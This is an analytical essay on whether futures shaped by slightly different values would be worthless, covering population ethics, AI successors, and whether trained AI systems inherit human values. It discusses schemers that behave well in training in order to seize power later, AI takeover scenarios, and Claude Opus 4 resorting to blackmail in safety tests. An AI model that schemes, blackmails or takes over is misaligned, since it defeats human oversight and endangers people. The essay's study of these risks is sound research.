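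The comparison is weaker than the appeal to nature and art, because someone with a varied life lives through all of it, while nobody lives through all the lives in a universe. Thornley's objection is serious for people who think that whatever is good must be good for someone. Others already reject that principle for different reasons, such as valuing equality even between people who will never know of each other. They have less reason to deny that variety can be good without being good for anyone.

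A reader of MacAskill's follow-up suggested that people could avoid monoculture without any new theory. If a good life requires relationships with people unlike oneself, copies of one happy person would not all be happy. The smallest thing worth copying might be a whole community, or even an improved Earth, and a universe of identical Earths seems much less dreary than a universe of identical moments. This point is sensible and would rule out the crudest forms of hedonium, but it does not answer MacAskill's question about whether the billionth identical Earth would be worth as much as the first.

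Another reader worried that the view favours inequality. If there are already a great many comfortable, ordinary lives, it might be better to give extra resources to one eccentric tycoon than to share them out. MacAskill agrees that this can happen, but only if the tycoon's life is different in kind, and being better off does not by itself make it so. He says that inequality is never an improvement if variety stays the same.

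### When suffering becomes cheap

On the Saturation View, the value of an experience depends on what already exists elsewhere, and the consequences are worst for pain. In the nine-square example, the turquoise experience lowered the world's value by 2. Suppose instead that each of its four squares already contained 99 units of suffering. Each square's score for suffering would rise only from 0.9900 to 0.9901. The experience would hurt the victim just as much, but it would lower the world's value by only 0.0004, about 5,000 times less than before.

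A trivial pleasure could then outweigh the victim's suffering. If the central square has no good experiences in it, adding one with a welfare of 0.001 raises the world's value by almost 0.001. Under the theory, creating the victim and the tiny pleasure together would make the world better. MacAskill calls this the "cheap suffering" problem, and he considers his view's treatment of very bad worlds the strongest argument against it.

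He could avoid it by letting suffering add up without limit while keeping the limit on good experiences. The draft rejects this option because it makes the theory fanatical. Without a limit on how bad things can get, some possible quantity of suffering would always be so large that people should give up a near-certain utopia to avoid a minuscule chance of it.

MacAskill also argues that any theory that limits how bad a universe can be faces similar problems if it tells people to maximise expected value. Suppose you think there is an even chance that the universe is otherwise empty or that it already contains enormous suffering. You can take an action that will create one barely happy life if the universe is empty, but make a trillion people suffer if it isn't. A theory with such a limit could recommend this action, because the extra suffering would hardly change the value of an already terrible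 universe.

MacAskill proposes to fix this by setting the limits so high that they rarely matter. If it took trillions of trillions of trillions of near-copies to get halfway to the maximum, almost every victim in any ordinary situation would count in full. The problem would arise only in worlds with astronomical numbers of very similar victims, where he thinks people's intuitions may be unreliable. But the theory was designed for universes full of copies, and he relies on intuitions about them when he says that Variety is better than Homogeneity.

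Some readers found it implausible that many different tortures would be worse than the same number of identical ones that hurt just as much. MacAskill has mixed feelings about this, and says that one version of his view could treat all bad experiences as a single kind, which would remove the difference between varied and identical tortures. It would not give suffering any more weight, though, because all suffering would then count towards the same limit.

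Good experiences raise a similar difficulty if the universe is infinite. A large enough universe might already contain endless examples of every kind of experience. Each kind would then already contribute as much value as it could, and nothing anyone did could make the world better or worse. MacAskill concedes that we may live in such a universe. He leans towards using a number system that includes infinitely small quantities, so that one more happy life would still add something. People could then rank their options, but ending a famine would be only an infinitely small improvement.

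### How much a universe of bliss would be worth

MacAskill connects his theory, the Saturation View, with the fragility of value. Katja Grace had answered Yudkowsky's example of a mind without boredom by saying that it doesn't seem hard to specify a future better than one endlessly repeated experience. If the Saturation View is roughly right, avoiding such repetition is not enough. A future full of joyful and very different lives could still achieve only a small fraction of the possible value if all those lives descended from human ways of living and none took the forms that AIs or aliens might enjoy.

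The value a universe of hedonium would lose depends on how much of the map one kind of experience can light. On a map of nine squares, one kind can reach two thirds of the maximum value. MacAskill thinks a realistic map would need at least trillions of trillions of places, each lighting only a tiny area around it. On a map with $10^{24}$ equal places, a kind of experience that lit a thousand of them could achieve at most $10^{-21}$ of the maximum.

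On MacAskill's theory, a universe of hedonium could be far better than the world today and still achieve only a tiny fraction of the best possible value. He says that two people in identical bliss are much better than one, and that the second adds almost as much value as the first. If the limits are as high as he suggests, a billion copies would be worth nearly a billion times as much as one.

Yudkowsky makes the stronger claim that a future without variety would have no value at all. One defence of this claim relies on the view, held by some people, that two minds with exactly the same experience amount to only one experience. A universe that replayed a single moment for ever would then contain just that moment. But on this view, a different shade of colour in the background of each copy would make it a new experience and restore almost all the value, whereas Yudkowsky, in his essay on boredom,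 treats a game level with slightly different colours as the same thing over again.

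## Whether futures shaped by other values would be worthless

A universe of repeated bliss would at least contain something that many people value. Yudkowsky's thesis also implies that futures built on values no human holds would have little or no value, and some people find this narrow-minded. An alien civilisation might be good in ways we can't foresee, just as a medieval monk could not have foreseen what is good about jazz.

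### The cosmopolitan objection

Yudkowsky calls this attitude *cosmopolitan* and says he learned it as a child from science fiction in which the villains enslaved aliens for not looking human. He replies in *Value is Fragile* that welcoming strange minds is itself a human value, which only some humans hold. A paperclip maximiser would not care how many kinds of mind existed. People who look forward to an alien future tend to assume, without noticing, that its beings will be conscious, enjoy themselves, make discoveries and choose freely. If nothing with power over the future wants such beings to exist, there is little reason to expect them.

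This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that whatever replaces us will surely be wonderful. It doesn't show that the values have to come from humans, since other minds might want similar things for their own reasons. The American economist Robin Hanson had read all the posts behind the essay and still disagreed with it. He asked whether the universe had been very lucky to produce human-like values. Yudkowsky replied that evolution's path looks lucky because we judge it by the values it gave us.

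That leaves open how often evolution elsewhere would produce something we would be glad of. According to a rough estimate in the same discussion, an evolved alien species has a high probability of feeling something like pleasure and pain, a medium probability of wanting steady novelty, and a low probability of having a sense of humour. For a carelessly built AI, the same three probabilities are medium, low and low. If this is roughly right, aliens could create much value without inheriting anything from us, and the thesis should require only that a goal system resemble human morals in the important respects.

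Yudkowsky and Soares returned to the objection in 2025, in the online supplement to their book. The page *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?* quotes Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, who asked whether it would be so bad if AIs killed us all, since other species had come and gone before us. Yudkowsky and Soares say that they care about minds of every kind, want people to build superintelligence one day, and would consider a future locked into twenty-first-century values dystopian. But they argue that most possible minds are not cosmopolitan in this way. A mind that wanted every star for its own project would leave no room for other civilisations, so people who love variety should not give it absolute power.

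The same page includes a parable by Soares about an AI that kills everyone, including the young civilisations around other stars, and fills the galaxies with puppet shows. The puppets' speeches are all different, so the result is complex, but nobody is watching. Someone who values complexity would presumably want more than this.

### Whether anyone would be there to enjoy it

In *Losing the Future*, another page of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares guess that there is "significantly less than a 50 percent chance" that a superintelligence would care about consciousness. They think it would be even less likely to care about happy experiences.

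Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect AIs to be conscious simply because they are intelligent. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, would not have played better if it had felt pleasure and pain. Yudkowsky and Soares also recall that some enthusiasts once insisted, wrongly, that the only realistic way to build AI was to copy a human brain neuron by neuron. They suspect that consciousness is likewise just one way of doing the brain's job. An AI that started out conscious might even remove its consciousness if it served no purpose. And if some very deep thinking did require consciousness, an AI whose goal was to make tiny titanium cubes would still use most of its matter for cubes rather than thinking.

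Yudkowsky and Soares call this a guess and say they would not be shocked to be wrong. They think pleasure and consciousness might be simple solutions to problems that many minds face, but that humour is much less likely to be one. This is more cautious than Yudkowsky's 2009 position. If there were a one-in-five chance of a universe full of happy minds, it would be odd to expect almost nothing of worth. They add that galaxies full of the smallest brains that can feel pleasure would still be a tragedy compared with what might have been, but this is different from claiming that those galaxies would contain nothing of worth.

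### Whether AIs could be good successors

In 2018, the AI researcher Paul Christiano asked which unaligned AIs would be good successors to humanity. He calls an AI *aligned* if it is trying to do what its operators want. An AI is a good successor, in his sense, if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of extinction and a 90 per cent chance of an aligned AI. If extinction is worth 0 and a future with an aligned AI is worth 1, a future under a good successor must be worth more than 0.9.

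Christiano accepted much of Yudkowsky's case. He thought people feel happy for their imagined AI descendants because they compare them to children, when they could just as reasonably compare them to corporations and picture an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe, pursuing its own strange version of profit. He also warned against confusing concern for an AI's welfare with approval of its goals, since we might owe kindness to a mind whose plans for the galaxy were terrible. He added that developers will be able to build AIs that are extremely good at seeming to deserve sympathy.

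Paul Christiano thought some unaligned AIs would be good successors. Suppose people simulated the Earth until an intelligent species evolved there, then gave that species control of the real world. Its values would come from much the same process as ours, so they would probably be about as good. Christiano guessed that what unaligned AIs wanted for themselves might make up for 25 per cent of the value people would lose by failing to align them, though he thought further work could change this estimate to zero or to more than 90 per cent. He still preferred an aligned AI, because it would give people time to think before they did anything irreversible.

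One reader objected that a successor we would be happy with must already share our values in the way that matters. This objection is partly about what "aligned" means, but it also shows why the simulated species is such a favourable case. Its values resemble ours because a similar history produced them, which could be true even if value is very fragile. The example is less reassuring about an AI with a different history.

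Matthew Barnett, in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, suspects people think poorly of unaligned AIs because they picture a paperclip maximiser or a mind with random preferences. A related argument on the Effective Altruism Forum is that even if unaligned AIs were only 70 per cent likely to be conscious, they might make up for this by being more conscious than we are, or more interested in creating happiness, which few humans try to maximise. Two people who argued at length on the forum about whether AI successors would be good found they barely disagreed. One thought unaligned AIs might achieve 10 to 30 per cent of the possible value if they took over, and the other estimated 15 per cent for unaligned AIs built tomorrow.

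Bentham's Bulldog, a pseudonymous philosophy blogger, went further in a 2026 guest post for Forethought, arguing that we should hand most high-stakes decisions to AIs that consider moral arguments and sometimes change their priorities as a result. According to the post, this would be much better than locking in current values or keeping humans in control. But an argument persuades only a mind that has some standard for judging arguments. Yudkowsky included "metamorals" in his thesis for this reason. An AI with very different standards might reflect for a million years and end up with values we would hate.

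How the successors take over also matters. In *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), the American blogger Scott Alexander says he could accept successors who were conscious, existed as distinct individuals and cared about art and philosophy. He is not sure AIs would meet these conditions, because although any capable AI would study physics, music might be an accident of the human brain. He then imagines a fleet of advanced, conscious aliens coming to kill everyone and take the Earth's resources. Most people would resist, and Alexander thinks they would be right to, because the worth of the aliens' civilisation doesn't give them a right to ours. He compares this to Native Americans, who were not being racist if they objected to colonists wiping them out.

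A commenter on Soares's earlier post *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* accepted the claim in its title but disputed that an AI that took over would care so little about humans that it killed them all. The commenter still thought an AI takeover would have about a 50 per cent chance of killing billions of people.

### Descendants whose values drift

Hanson thinks that Yudkowsky holds AIs to a standard that our own descendants would not meet. In his 2023 Quillette essay *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children*, he describes future human-level AIs as "literally our descendants", and argues that natural selection favours people who support their descendants, however strange those descendants are. This is not his best argument, because AIs will not carry our genes, and people who use contraception already ignore what natural selection favours.

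Hanson makes a stronger case in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), a response to Yudkowsky and Soares's book. As he understands it, they argue that training reveals little about what a mind will want once it is powerful, that most of the things it might want would lead it to kill us, and that joy and value are too rare to arise by luck. Hanson replies that the same reasoning applies to any descendants who change through selection or training. Human values have already changed enormously, often through competition, chance and new technology rather than careful thought about ethics. If future generations keep changing and come to outnumber the people who haven't changed, the argument implies that they will kill those people and that nobody will be happy afterwards.

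Some people told Hanson that AIs might change faster. He answered that human culture also changes quickly, and that the number of events people live through should matter more than the number of years. Others said human desires are less pliable, and he replied that culture makes us very pliable too. Frank Lantz, who designed a well-known computer game about a paperclip maximiser, describes the dispute in *Tales from the Drift Wars*. Much of the dispute depends on whether people have a stable core of values beneath the changes. One reader of Hanson's blog thought they do, since anything our biological descendants come up with will be something a human brain can want.

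Hanson is right that Yudkowsky's argument does not depend on whether a mind runs on silicon. But someone who finds the argument convincing could respond by worrying more about drift rather than less about AI. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, Hanson does identify a difference that matters, which is that a single AI that suddenly took over would be less likely than a whole changing world to respect the property of obsolete humans. Gradual change also gives people a chance to react. Hanson doubts that all our influence has to come early, and thinks there may be a long period in which people can reward good behaviour and discourage bad. If he is right, AIs are less dangerous than Yudkowsky and Soares think, whether or not they count as descendants.

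### If other people's ideal futures look worthless too

In *An Even Deeper Atheism* (2024), Carlsmith applies the argument to people alive today. The title's "atheism" is a refusal to trust that anything outside one's control will turn out well. Yudkowsky does not trust AIs with the future but has some trust in humans, and Carlsmith asks what justifies the exception.

Several of Carlsmith's friends would be happy with a universe that repeated the best experience forever, or with one in which everybody lived in an experience machine. Yudkowsky uses both as examples of how all value could be lost. If Carlsmith's friends would still hold these views on reflection, they are hardly better than paperclip maximisers from Yudkowsky's point of view. Even two groups of hedonists might want to fill the universe with slightly different kinds of bliss. If small differences in values are enough to remove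 almost all value, each group would find the other's universe nearly worthless.

Carlsmith extends this logic to an absurd conclusion that neither he nor Yudkowsky accepts. Reading a book or falling in love may change your values a little, so you could not trust your future self either, and the universe's only hope would be for you to become its dictator at once. Anyone who rejects this conclusion but still expects AIs with slightly wrong values to ruin everything has to explain why the two cases differ.

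People might agree about values once they had learned more and thought longer, because they share bodies, genes and much of their culture. Carlsmith calls the hope that they would agree convenient and points out that nobody has defended it properly. Yudkowsky himself argues that reality corrects false beliefs but not bad goals, so minds that reflect can settle on many different goals without contradicting themselves. That seems as true of humans as of AIs. Soares expects the first advanced AIs to have a mess of conflicting drives and to resolve the conflicts in ways that depend on small details, and human minds are rather similar.

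Another answer draws on Dai's point that most human wants need few resources, so everyone could satisfy them in a rich enough world. That point doesn't apply to a wish to fill as many galaxies as possible. If limited wants make humans safe for one another, developers could also try to give AIs limited wants.

The kind of difference between two sets of values may matter more than its size. In the example of the budget divided among three goods, slightly wrong weights did little damage, while leaving out a good could destroy everything. Perhaps most people value roughly the same things in different proportions. They could then live happily in one another's ideal futures, provided that each good counts for less as there is more of it. This seems the best defence of treating ordinary human disagreements differently from a preference for paperclips. But it would also apply to an AI that had all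 our values in slightly different proportions, though not to the friends who give no weight to variety or contact with reality.

The remaining objection is that no one will have complete control. Carlsmith observes that societies have never depended on everyone having the same utility function. They use checks and balances so that people don't have to rely on what their neighbours would do with absolute power. Hanson argues similarly in *Seek Peace, Not Values* that trade, contracts, law and treaties already keep the peace between people who look, talk and act differently. In *Prefer Law To Values*, he recommends choosing robots as people might choose immigrants, for being productive and obeying the law. One reader of Carlsmith's essay added that if powerful strangers with different values were always bad for us, ordinary population growth would be too. Yet few people would expect to be better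 off on an Earth with 800 million people than on one with 8 billion.

This is a good reason to avoid creating a dictator of any kind, but it has limits. Hanson's advice about robots applies only until they become vastly more capable than humans. After that, people might have nothing to trade and no way to enforce a contract. Carlsmith also notes that a world shared by staple maximisers and drawing-pin maximisers would be a bad place even though it had no dictator. He concludes that those with good values don't need to rule everything, but they do need enough power to protect those values. On the podcast The Trajectory, he describes a worthy successor to today's humanity as a civilisation that grows wiser with the help of AI, rather than a single superior being.

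### Why a very good future may be a narrow target

Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill reach a conclusion close to Yudkowsky's, but their argument does not rely on AI. In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), they define a *best feasible future* as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A *eutopia* has at least 90 per cent of that value, and a *mostly-great* future has at least 50 per cent. They set the value of extinction at zero and use gambles to measure the value of other futures. For example, a future is worth half as much as a best feasible future if you would be indifferent between it and a coin toss between a best feasible future and extinction.

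Their test case is a *common-sense utopia*, in which a hundred billion people at a time live very happy and free lives, war has ended and nature has recovered. Even this society might have a grave flaw. It might own conscious digital minds as property, create far fewer happy people than it could, misunderstand what makes a life go well, or choose lives that are too alike. Its citizens might never notice, just as many people in slave-owning societies saw nothing wrong with slavery.

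Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of the future may be a product of several factors, so that a low score on any one of them makes the total value low. A future that scores 0.9 on four factors and 0.1 on a fifth is worth only 0.07, though its average score is 0.74. In their simplest model, each factor is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average future is worth 0.03, and one at the 99.9th percentile is worth 0.48. Only about one future in 65 is worth at least half that much.

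Nearly all of this effect comes from multiplying the five factors. If value were their average instead, about 69 per cent of futures would be worth at least half as much as one at the 99.9th percentile. A long list of possible mistakes therefore doesn't by itself show that highly valuable futures are rare, because each mistake might subtract only a little value.

Moorhouse and MacAskill therefore also offer an argument that does not depend on the model. They call a moral view *fussy* if it implies that mostly-great futures are very unlikely, say below 1 per cent, unless people make a serious effort to bring about the best outcomes, and *easygoing* if it implies that such futures are likely.

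Views on which value grows in proportion to resources, without limit, are fussy. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the best feasible value. Moorhouse and MacAskill also think the best uses of matter are probably far better than almost all the others, so a civilisation that put every galaxy to a merely good use would still lose most of the value.

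A limit on value would make the target easier to hit if a civilisation could get close to the limit without doing everything right. A limit on the total value of the universe may not help in this way, because the universe may contain vast numbers of other civilisations. Humanity could then make only a tiny difference to the total. Any smooth curve is almost straight over a short enough stretch, so within our reach value would still grow roughly in proportion to resources.

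The limit could instead apply only to what humanity adds. Suppose that good things worth $g$ and bad things worth $b$ each count according to the function

$$f(x) = \frac{x}{1+x}$$

where 1 unit is a common-sense utopia around one star. That utopia is then worth 0.5, half of the maximum. Now take a civilisation that fills $10^{22}$ stars with happiness, except for two stars' worth of suffering. If goods and bads count separately, its value is

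$$f(g) - f(b) \approx 1 - \frac{2}{3} = \frac{1}{3}$$

so it would be worse than the single utopia. On this kind of view, almost any suffering rules out a mostly-great future.

If the bads are subtracted from the goods before the limit applies, the same civilisation is worth almost 1, and the view is easygoing. But this view has an odd consequence. A future with a million galaxies of suffering and just enough galaxies of happiness to cancel them out would be worth zero, the same as extinction, yet adding one utopian star would make it a mostly-great future. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that easygoing views are rare and not very plausible.

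I would not expect everyone to follow them.

### A small share of the best, and nothing at all

Many people will balk at the implications. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that, if their conclusion is right, a 60–40 gamble between eutopia and extinction would be better than many guaranteed futures that seem wonderful. On a view that puts no upper limit on value, even a 0.001 per cent chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia.

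These comparisons depend on measuring every future as a share of the best one. Suppose the best feasible future has a value of $10^{22}$, a common-sense utopia around one star has a value of 1, a universe of paperclips has 0, and a star system full of torture has −1. The last three are almost identical as shares of the best, even though the utopia contains a hundred billion happy people at any time, the paperclip universe contains nobody, and the last star system is full of torture.

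Yudkowsky's phrase "almost nothing of worth" could describe either a future with a tiny share of the best future's value or an empty universe. He evidently means the second, since he says that we would not mourn the loss of such a future. *No Easy Eutopia* supports only the claim that a future shaped by slightly different values would have a tiny share of the best future's value, so it doesn't show that such a future would be empty or bad. On MacAskill's Saturation View, for instance, a universe of hedonium has only a tiny share of that value but is neither empty nor bad.

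### Hitting a narrow target by aiming at it

People may reach a mostly-great future by aiming for it, even if they would be unlikely to reach one by accident. In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether humanity would steer towards such a future, and they use aircraft as a comparison. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a machine that flies, but aircraft are common because engineers looked for those few.

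It might do so if most people came to hold the right moral view and wanted to act on it. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt this will happen. People now agree that health and wealth are good, but these help with almost any goal, and the agreement may break down once technology lets everyone pursue exactly what they want. People have also done little moral reflection so far, and their views may move further apart as they do more, like walkers who leave the same spot in different directions.

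Great wealth might make people more generous, since there is only so much they can usefully spend on themselves, but the evidence so far is discouraging. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5 per cent return. They give away about $50 billion a year, or 6 per cent of that income.

Moorhouse and MacAskill are more hopeful about trade. Suppose most people want a common-sense utopia and a small minority wants as much happiness as possible. The majority could keep the Milky Way and let the minority have all the other galaxies, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. The minority's small size would not matter much as long as it had something to bargain with.

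Trade works less well between groups that both want unlimited resources. Carlsmith's two kinds of hedonist could divide the galaxies, but neither would gain much from the other's half. They would do better if some compromise satisfied both. For example, people who value bliss and people who value wisdom could create beings with plenty of each. Threats could also undo the gains from trade. A person who cares nothing for animals could threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless someone who does care hands over resources. If people carried out even a few such threats, the suffering could outweigh a great deal of good.

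MacAskill once thought that the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, was less than 1 per cent of what it could be. He raised his estimate to nearly 10 per cent because of the arguments about convergence and trade, then lowered it to between 5 and 10 per cent after closer analysis. These are personal judgments, but they show that someone can think a very good future is hard to reach without thinking it is hopeless.

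Both routes require power to stay spread among people with different values. A small ruling group might not include anyone with the right view, and a single AI with lasting control would have no need to trade. The case for hope therefore doesn't resolve Yudkowsky's worry about such an AI, unless the AI aims at what is good.

Whether a future shaped by other values would be worthless depends on why minds agree about values when they do. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe three possibilities: hardly any minds with different starting points would converge, humans would converge with one another but not with AIs or aliens, or many humans, AIs and aliens would all converge. Yudkowsky's position is closest to the second. Moorhouse and MacAskill find it less plausible than the other two, because human nature seems too vague to lead everyone to the same specific values. Anything strong enough to do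 that, such as moral arguments that any reflective mind would find compelling, might lead AIs to those values as well.

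## Whether AI systems made by training would fall under the argument

An AI that got its goal from a lottery would almost certainly not share human values. Suppose it takes $K$ bits to specify those values, and a machine's goal is a string of $K$ bits that somebody picks by tossing a coin $K$ times. The chance of getting the right string is

$$P = 2^{-K}$$

With Yudkowsky's placeholder of 13,333 bits, the chance that a random string of that length is the right one is about 1 in $10^{4014}$. Even if a trillion strings were good enough, the chance would be only about 1 in $10^{4002}$.

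People often have something like this in mind when they say that most possible minds would not care about us. They are right about minds chosen by lottery, but AI systems are made by training. A neural network starts out with random numbers, and training adjusts them in many small steps, each meant to improve the network's performance on some examples. For a language model, the examples run to trillions of words, which is easily enough text to hold 13,333 bits about what people want. We can't tell from the size of $K$ whether training puts those bits into the system's goals.

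### Counting minds and counting programs

"Most possible minds" has no definite meaning until somebody says how to draw a mind at random. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a straight line drawn at random across a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle with its corners on the circle. If you pick the line's two ends at random on the circle, the probability is 1/3. If you pick a random point on a random radius and draw the line through it at right angles to the radius, the probability is 1/2. If you pick the line's midpoint at random from the whole disc, it is 1/4.

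One reader answered that almost any way of sampling possible minds would make friendly ones rare, unless somebody had built friendliness into the method. If you filled an enormous neural network with random numbers, a few of the results might be superintelligent, and an extremely small fraction of those would be friendly. The post's author replied that hardly any of the DNA sequences that would produce something at least as intelligent as a mouse would produce legs, yet it isn't hard to find a selection process that favours legs. Nobody knows how hard it is to find a selection process that favours not killing people, and we can't find out by counting sequences.

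In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024) raised the more damaging objection that the same reasoning would imply that machine learning is impossible. They were responding to an argument in an earlier report by Carlsmith that training may produce *schemers*, AIs that behave well in training only so that they can gain power later. According to this argument, training should be expected to produce a schemer because many different goals would give an AI a reason to scheme, while only a few would make it behave well sincerely.

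Belrose and Pope apply this to a network that learned to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, and the network saw only 992 problems. If training picked at random from all the rules that fit those problems, the network would get each new sum right one time in 19,999. But such networks learn to add numbers they have never seen. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained other networks to fail on new examples by rewarding failure. Those networks were nearly perfect on their training examples and no better than chance on others. They were often very close to the good networks that ordinary training finds, yet ordinary training somehow avoids them.

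Belrose and Pope put the chance that future AIs will spontaneously start scheming at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less. The replies to the addition example show why it can't justify nearly that much confidence.

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, replied that they had counted the wrong things. Training searches among ways of building a network, and a simple rule can be built in many more ways than a complicated one. Suppose a program has 20,000 bits of memory. A table of the 992 answers takes up more than 14,000 of them, which leaves fewer than 6,000 bits that can take any value. If a general rule for adding takes 1,000 bits, 19,000 are left over. There are then more than $2^{13{,}000}$ times as many programs that add as programs that look up the answers in a table. With this way of counting, the argument predicts that networks will learn to add.

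Steven Byrnes, another safety researcher, thinks that counting programs and preferring simple ones amount to the same argument, and that it again supports a pessimistic conclusion when applied to goals. An AI might want a great many things, and helpfulness is only one of them. A network that learns the wrong rule for adding will give wrong answers, so training can correct it. But a clever enough schemer gives the right answers whatever its goal, so its training examples don't rule out any goal.

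That difference between goals and sums is real, but it applies only to an AI that can plan deception over a long period before its goal is settled. Byrnes agrees that counting is negligible evidence if there are other reasons to think scheming isn't a realistic possibility. An AI that learned to be helpful before it learned to scheme would already have a goal to protect, and that goal might be the right one. So the outcome depends on the order in which training produces abilities and motives, and neither kind of counting can determine that order.

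### Whether learning removes the difficulty

In Yudkowsky's examples of fragile value, somebody writes down a list of human values and leaves one out. In 2019, Katja Grace compared this to describing a face and forgetting to mention its nostrils. Programs that learn from photographs generate faces with nostrils, though nobody specified them, and most of these faces look realistic. Grace guessed that a machine that learned what human flourishing looks like would also make small errors, but that these would matter much less than leaving out consciousness.

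The comparison with face generators is a strong reason not to expect a learned goal to lack just one item from a list of human values. But a face generator is trained to produce pictures like those in its training data. An optimiser would search for the picture that a face recogniser scored highest, and that picture might look very different from any photograph.

Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, thought that language models had already solved much of a problem that MIRI once expected to be hard. He agreed that MIRI's researchers had always expected a superintelligence to understand human values, but he thought they had also expected difficulty in producing a usable function that judges outcomes much as people would. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, came close to being such a function, because it could usually give a sensible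 answer when asked whether a described outcome was good.

Barnett's evidence includes a 2017 talk in which Nate Soares discussed the Disney film *Fantasia*, where Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares called this "pretty realistic" for a fictional depiction of AI, and explained that Mickey's instructions left out other things he cared about. Barnett did not expect near-future AIs to fail dramatically at such tasks. He concluded that the complexity of value shows only that machines must learn our values instead of having programmers write them in, and that this is little evidence about how hard alignment is.

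Yudkowsky replied that he was concerned with a machine's preferences, not its predictions, a point he repeated later in his note on the burning-building story. Barnett answered that he had never accused MIRI of expecting a superintelligence to misunderstand people. A commenter then tried to state the remaining disagreement, suggesting that if a programmer can write "ask GPT what is good", the target is no longer complicated, because the instruction is very short.

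Another participant pointed out that "ring a random telephone number and ask whoever answers" is also very short, and nobody thinks it solves part of the alignment problem. Others found the comparison unfair. A stranger would be slower than a superintelligence and would not know enough about its plans to judge them, whereas a language model could be built into the system and follow its reasoning. Both sides have a point. The telephone example shows that a short instruction is only as good as the judge it refers to, and Barnett claimed that the judge had become much better.

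He set the standard at ordinary human judgment, which may be too low for a system that searches for the outcome its judge rates highest. People are good at judging outcomes they might meet in life, but they would be much worse at judging one that a superintelligence had designed to win their approval. Reward models, which are also learned judges, already judge badly when something optimises hard against them.

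The odds of getting the right goal also depend on the concepts a network has already learned. Suppose a network has a concept of what people want, and pointing to it takes only 20 bits. A random pointer would then hit it about once in a million tries, and training would need to supply only 20 bits to select it. But a pointer to "what people will approve of" may be just as short, and in training the two concepts will nearly always lead to the same behaviour. The problem posed by complexity is then to select among a few simple concepts that are easy to confuse. This is a smaller problem than finding one string among $10^{4014}$, but a wrong choice could still be disastrous.

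Another reason Yudkowsky took little comfort from language models was that he would not want to put a model of how people talk about morality in charge of a superintelligence. He would rather give the machine values such as corrigibility or low impact, which he said are missing from the training data because humans don't have them. A reader replied that people write about these values all the time. Such writing seems enough to teach a system what the words mean if it can learn concepts from descriptions, but it is unclear whether training would make the system act on those values.

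### A tangle of drives

Yudkowsky and Soares make their case about training in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the book's online supplement includes an example in which someone trains an AI to paint a barn red. The AI might come to care about red barns, but it might also come to like moving its arm in smooth, regular patterns, seeing bright colours, or getting approving looks from its trainer. Any of these would get the barn painted, and Yudkowsky and Soares think the AI would most likely end up with a collection of such preferences. If it became much more intelligent, it would find better ways of satisfying them that had nothing to do with barns. Another page, *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, predicts that human extinction would be a side effect.

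Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (November 2025) restates the book's argument in three premises. The first is that current methods produce AIs with a tangle of strange drives that happened to earn high rewards in training. The second is that such an AI most wants a world that humans would find basically valueless. The third is that a superintelligent one would be able to take over and create that world.

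This differs somewhat from the argument of *Value is Fragile*. In a comment that Carlsmith quotes, Yudkowsky says that the book makes little use of the older thesis because developers are "not likely to get that kind of close miss", such as an AI that cares about love, happiness and novelty but not music. He expects an AI whose goals are partly right in training, but whose favourite outcomes in a wider world are nothing like what anybody hoped for. If he is right, whether training leads to large errors matters more than whether value is fragile to small ones.

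The barn example shows that good work is compatible with many motives, but not which motives are likely. The book's main evidence on that question is natural selection, which favoured genetic fitness and produced people who want other things. Carlsmith thinks the comparison fails in an important way. Evolution could not have made our ancestors care about genetic fitness directly, because they had no such concept. A language model learns what "honest" and "helpful" mean from human text before anyone trains it to be either, so its motives can be based on those concepts.

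*Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a response to the book, criticises Yudkowsky and Soares for never presenting a theory that data could refute. Carlsmith raises a related worry that people treat an AI's bad behaviour as evidence that alignment is hard but ignore its good behaviour. Suppose pessimists expect an AI to behave badly in 60 per cent of new situations, while optimists expect 20 per cent. Each bad result should then triple the odds that the pessimists are right, and each good one should halve them. A commenter replied that Yudkowsky and Soares had always expected weak AIs to behave well, so good behaviour tells them little. That is a fair defence, but it means they can't count a weak AI's bad behaviour for much either, unless only their theory predicts that kind of behaviour.

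### How trained motives have carried over so far

On the supplement's page *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, Yudkowsky and Soares grant that modern AIs are helpful to most users most of the time. They argue that only unusual situations can distinguish an AI that deeply wants to help from one whose drives usually lead it to help. Their examples include Claude Opus 4, which resorted to blackmail in safety tests.

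Small experiments have produced clear failures. Langosco and colleagues trained an AI to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. It learned to run to the right and would pass a coin that was somewhere else. Another of their systems learned to open chests with keys, and when keys were plentiful it collected them and neglected the chests. But moving the coin in a couple of per cent of the training rounds was enough to produce an AI that went for the coin, even though countless odd rules would also have fitted those rounds. However, the experimenters knew what to vary, and the developers of a much more complicated system may not.

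Larger systems with broader training have done better in some respects. For example, language models trained to follow instructions in English also follow them in other languages. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, published in June 2026, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that as systems become more capable and meet a wider range of situations, their goals go wrong in fewer ways, much as people's do. He says no existing example comes close to the kind of failure that would lead an AI to disempower humanity.

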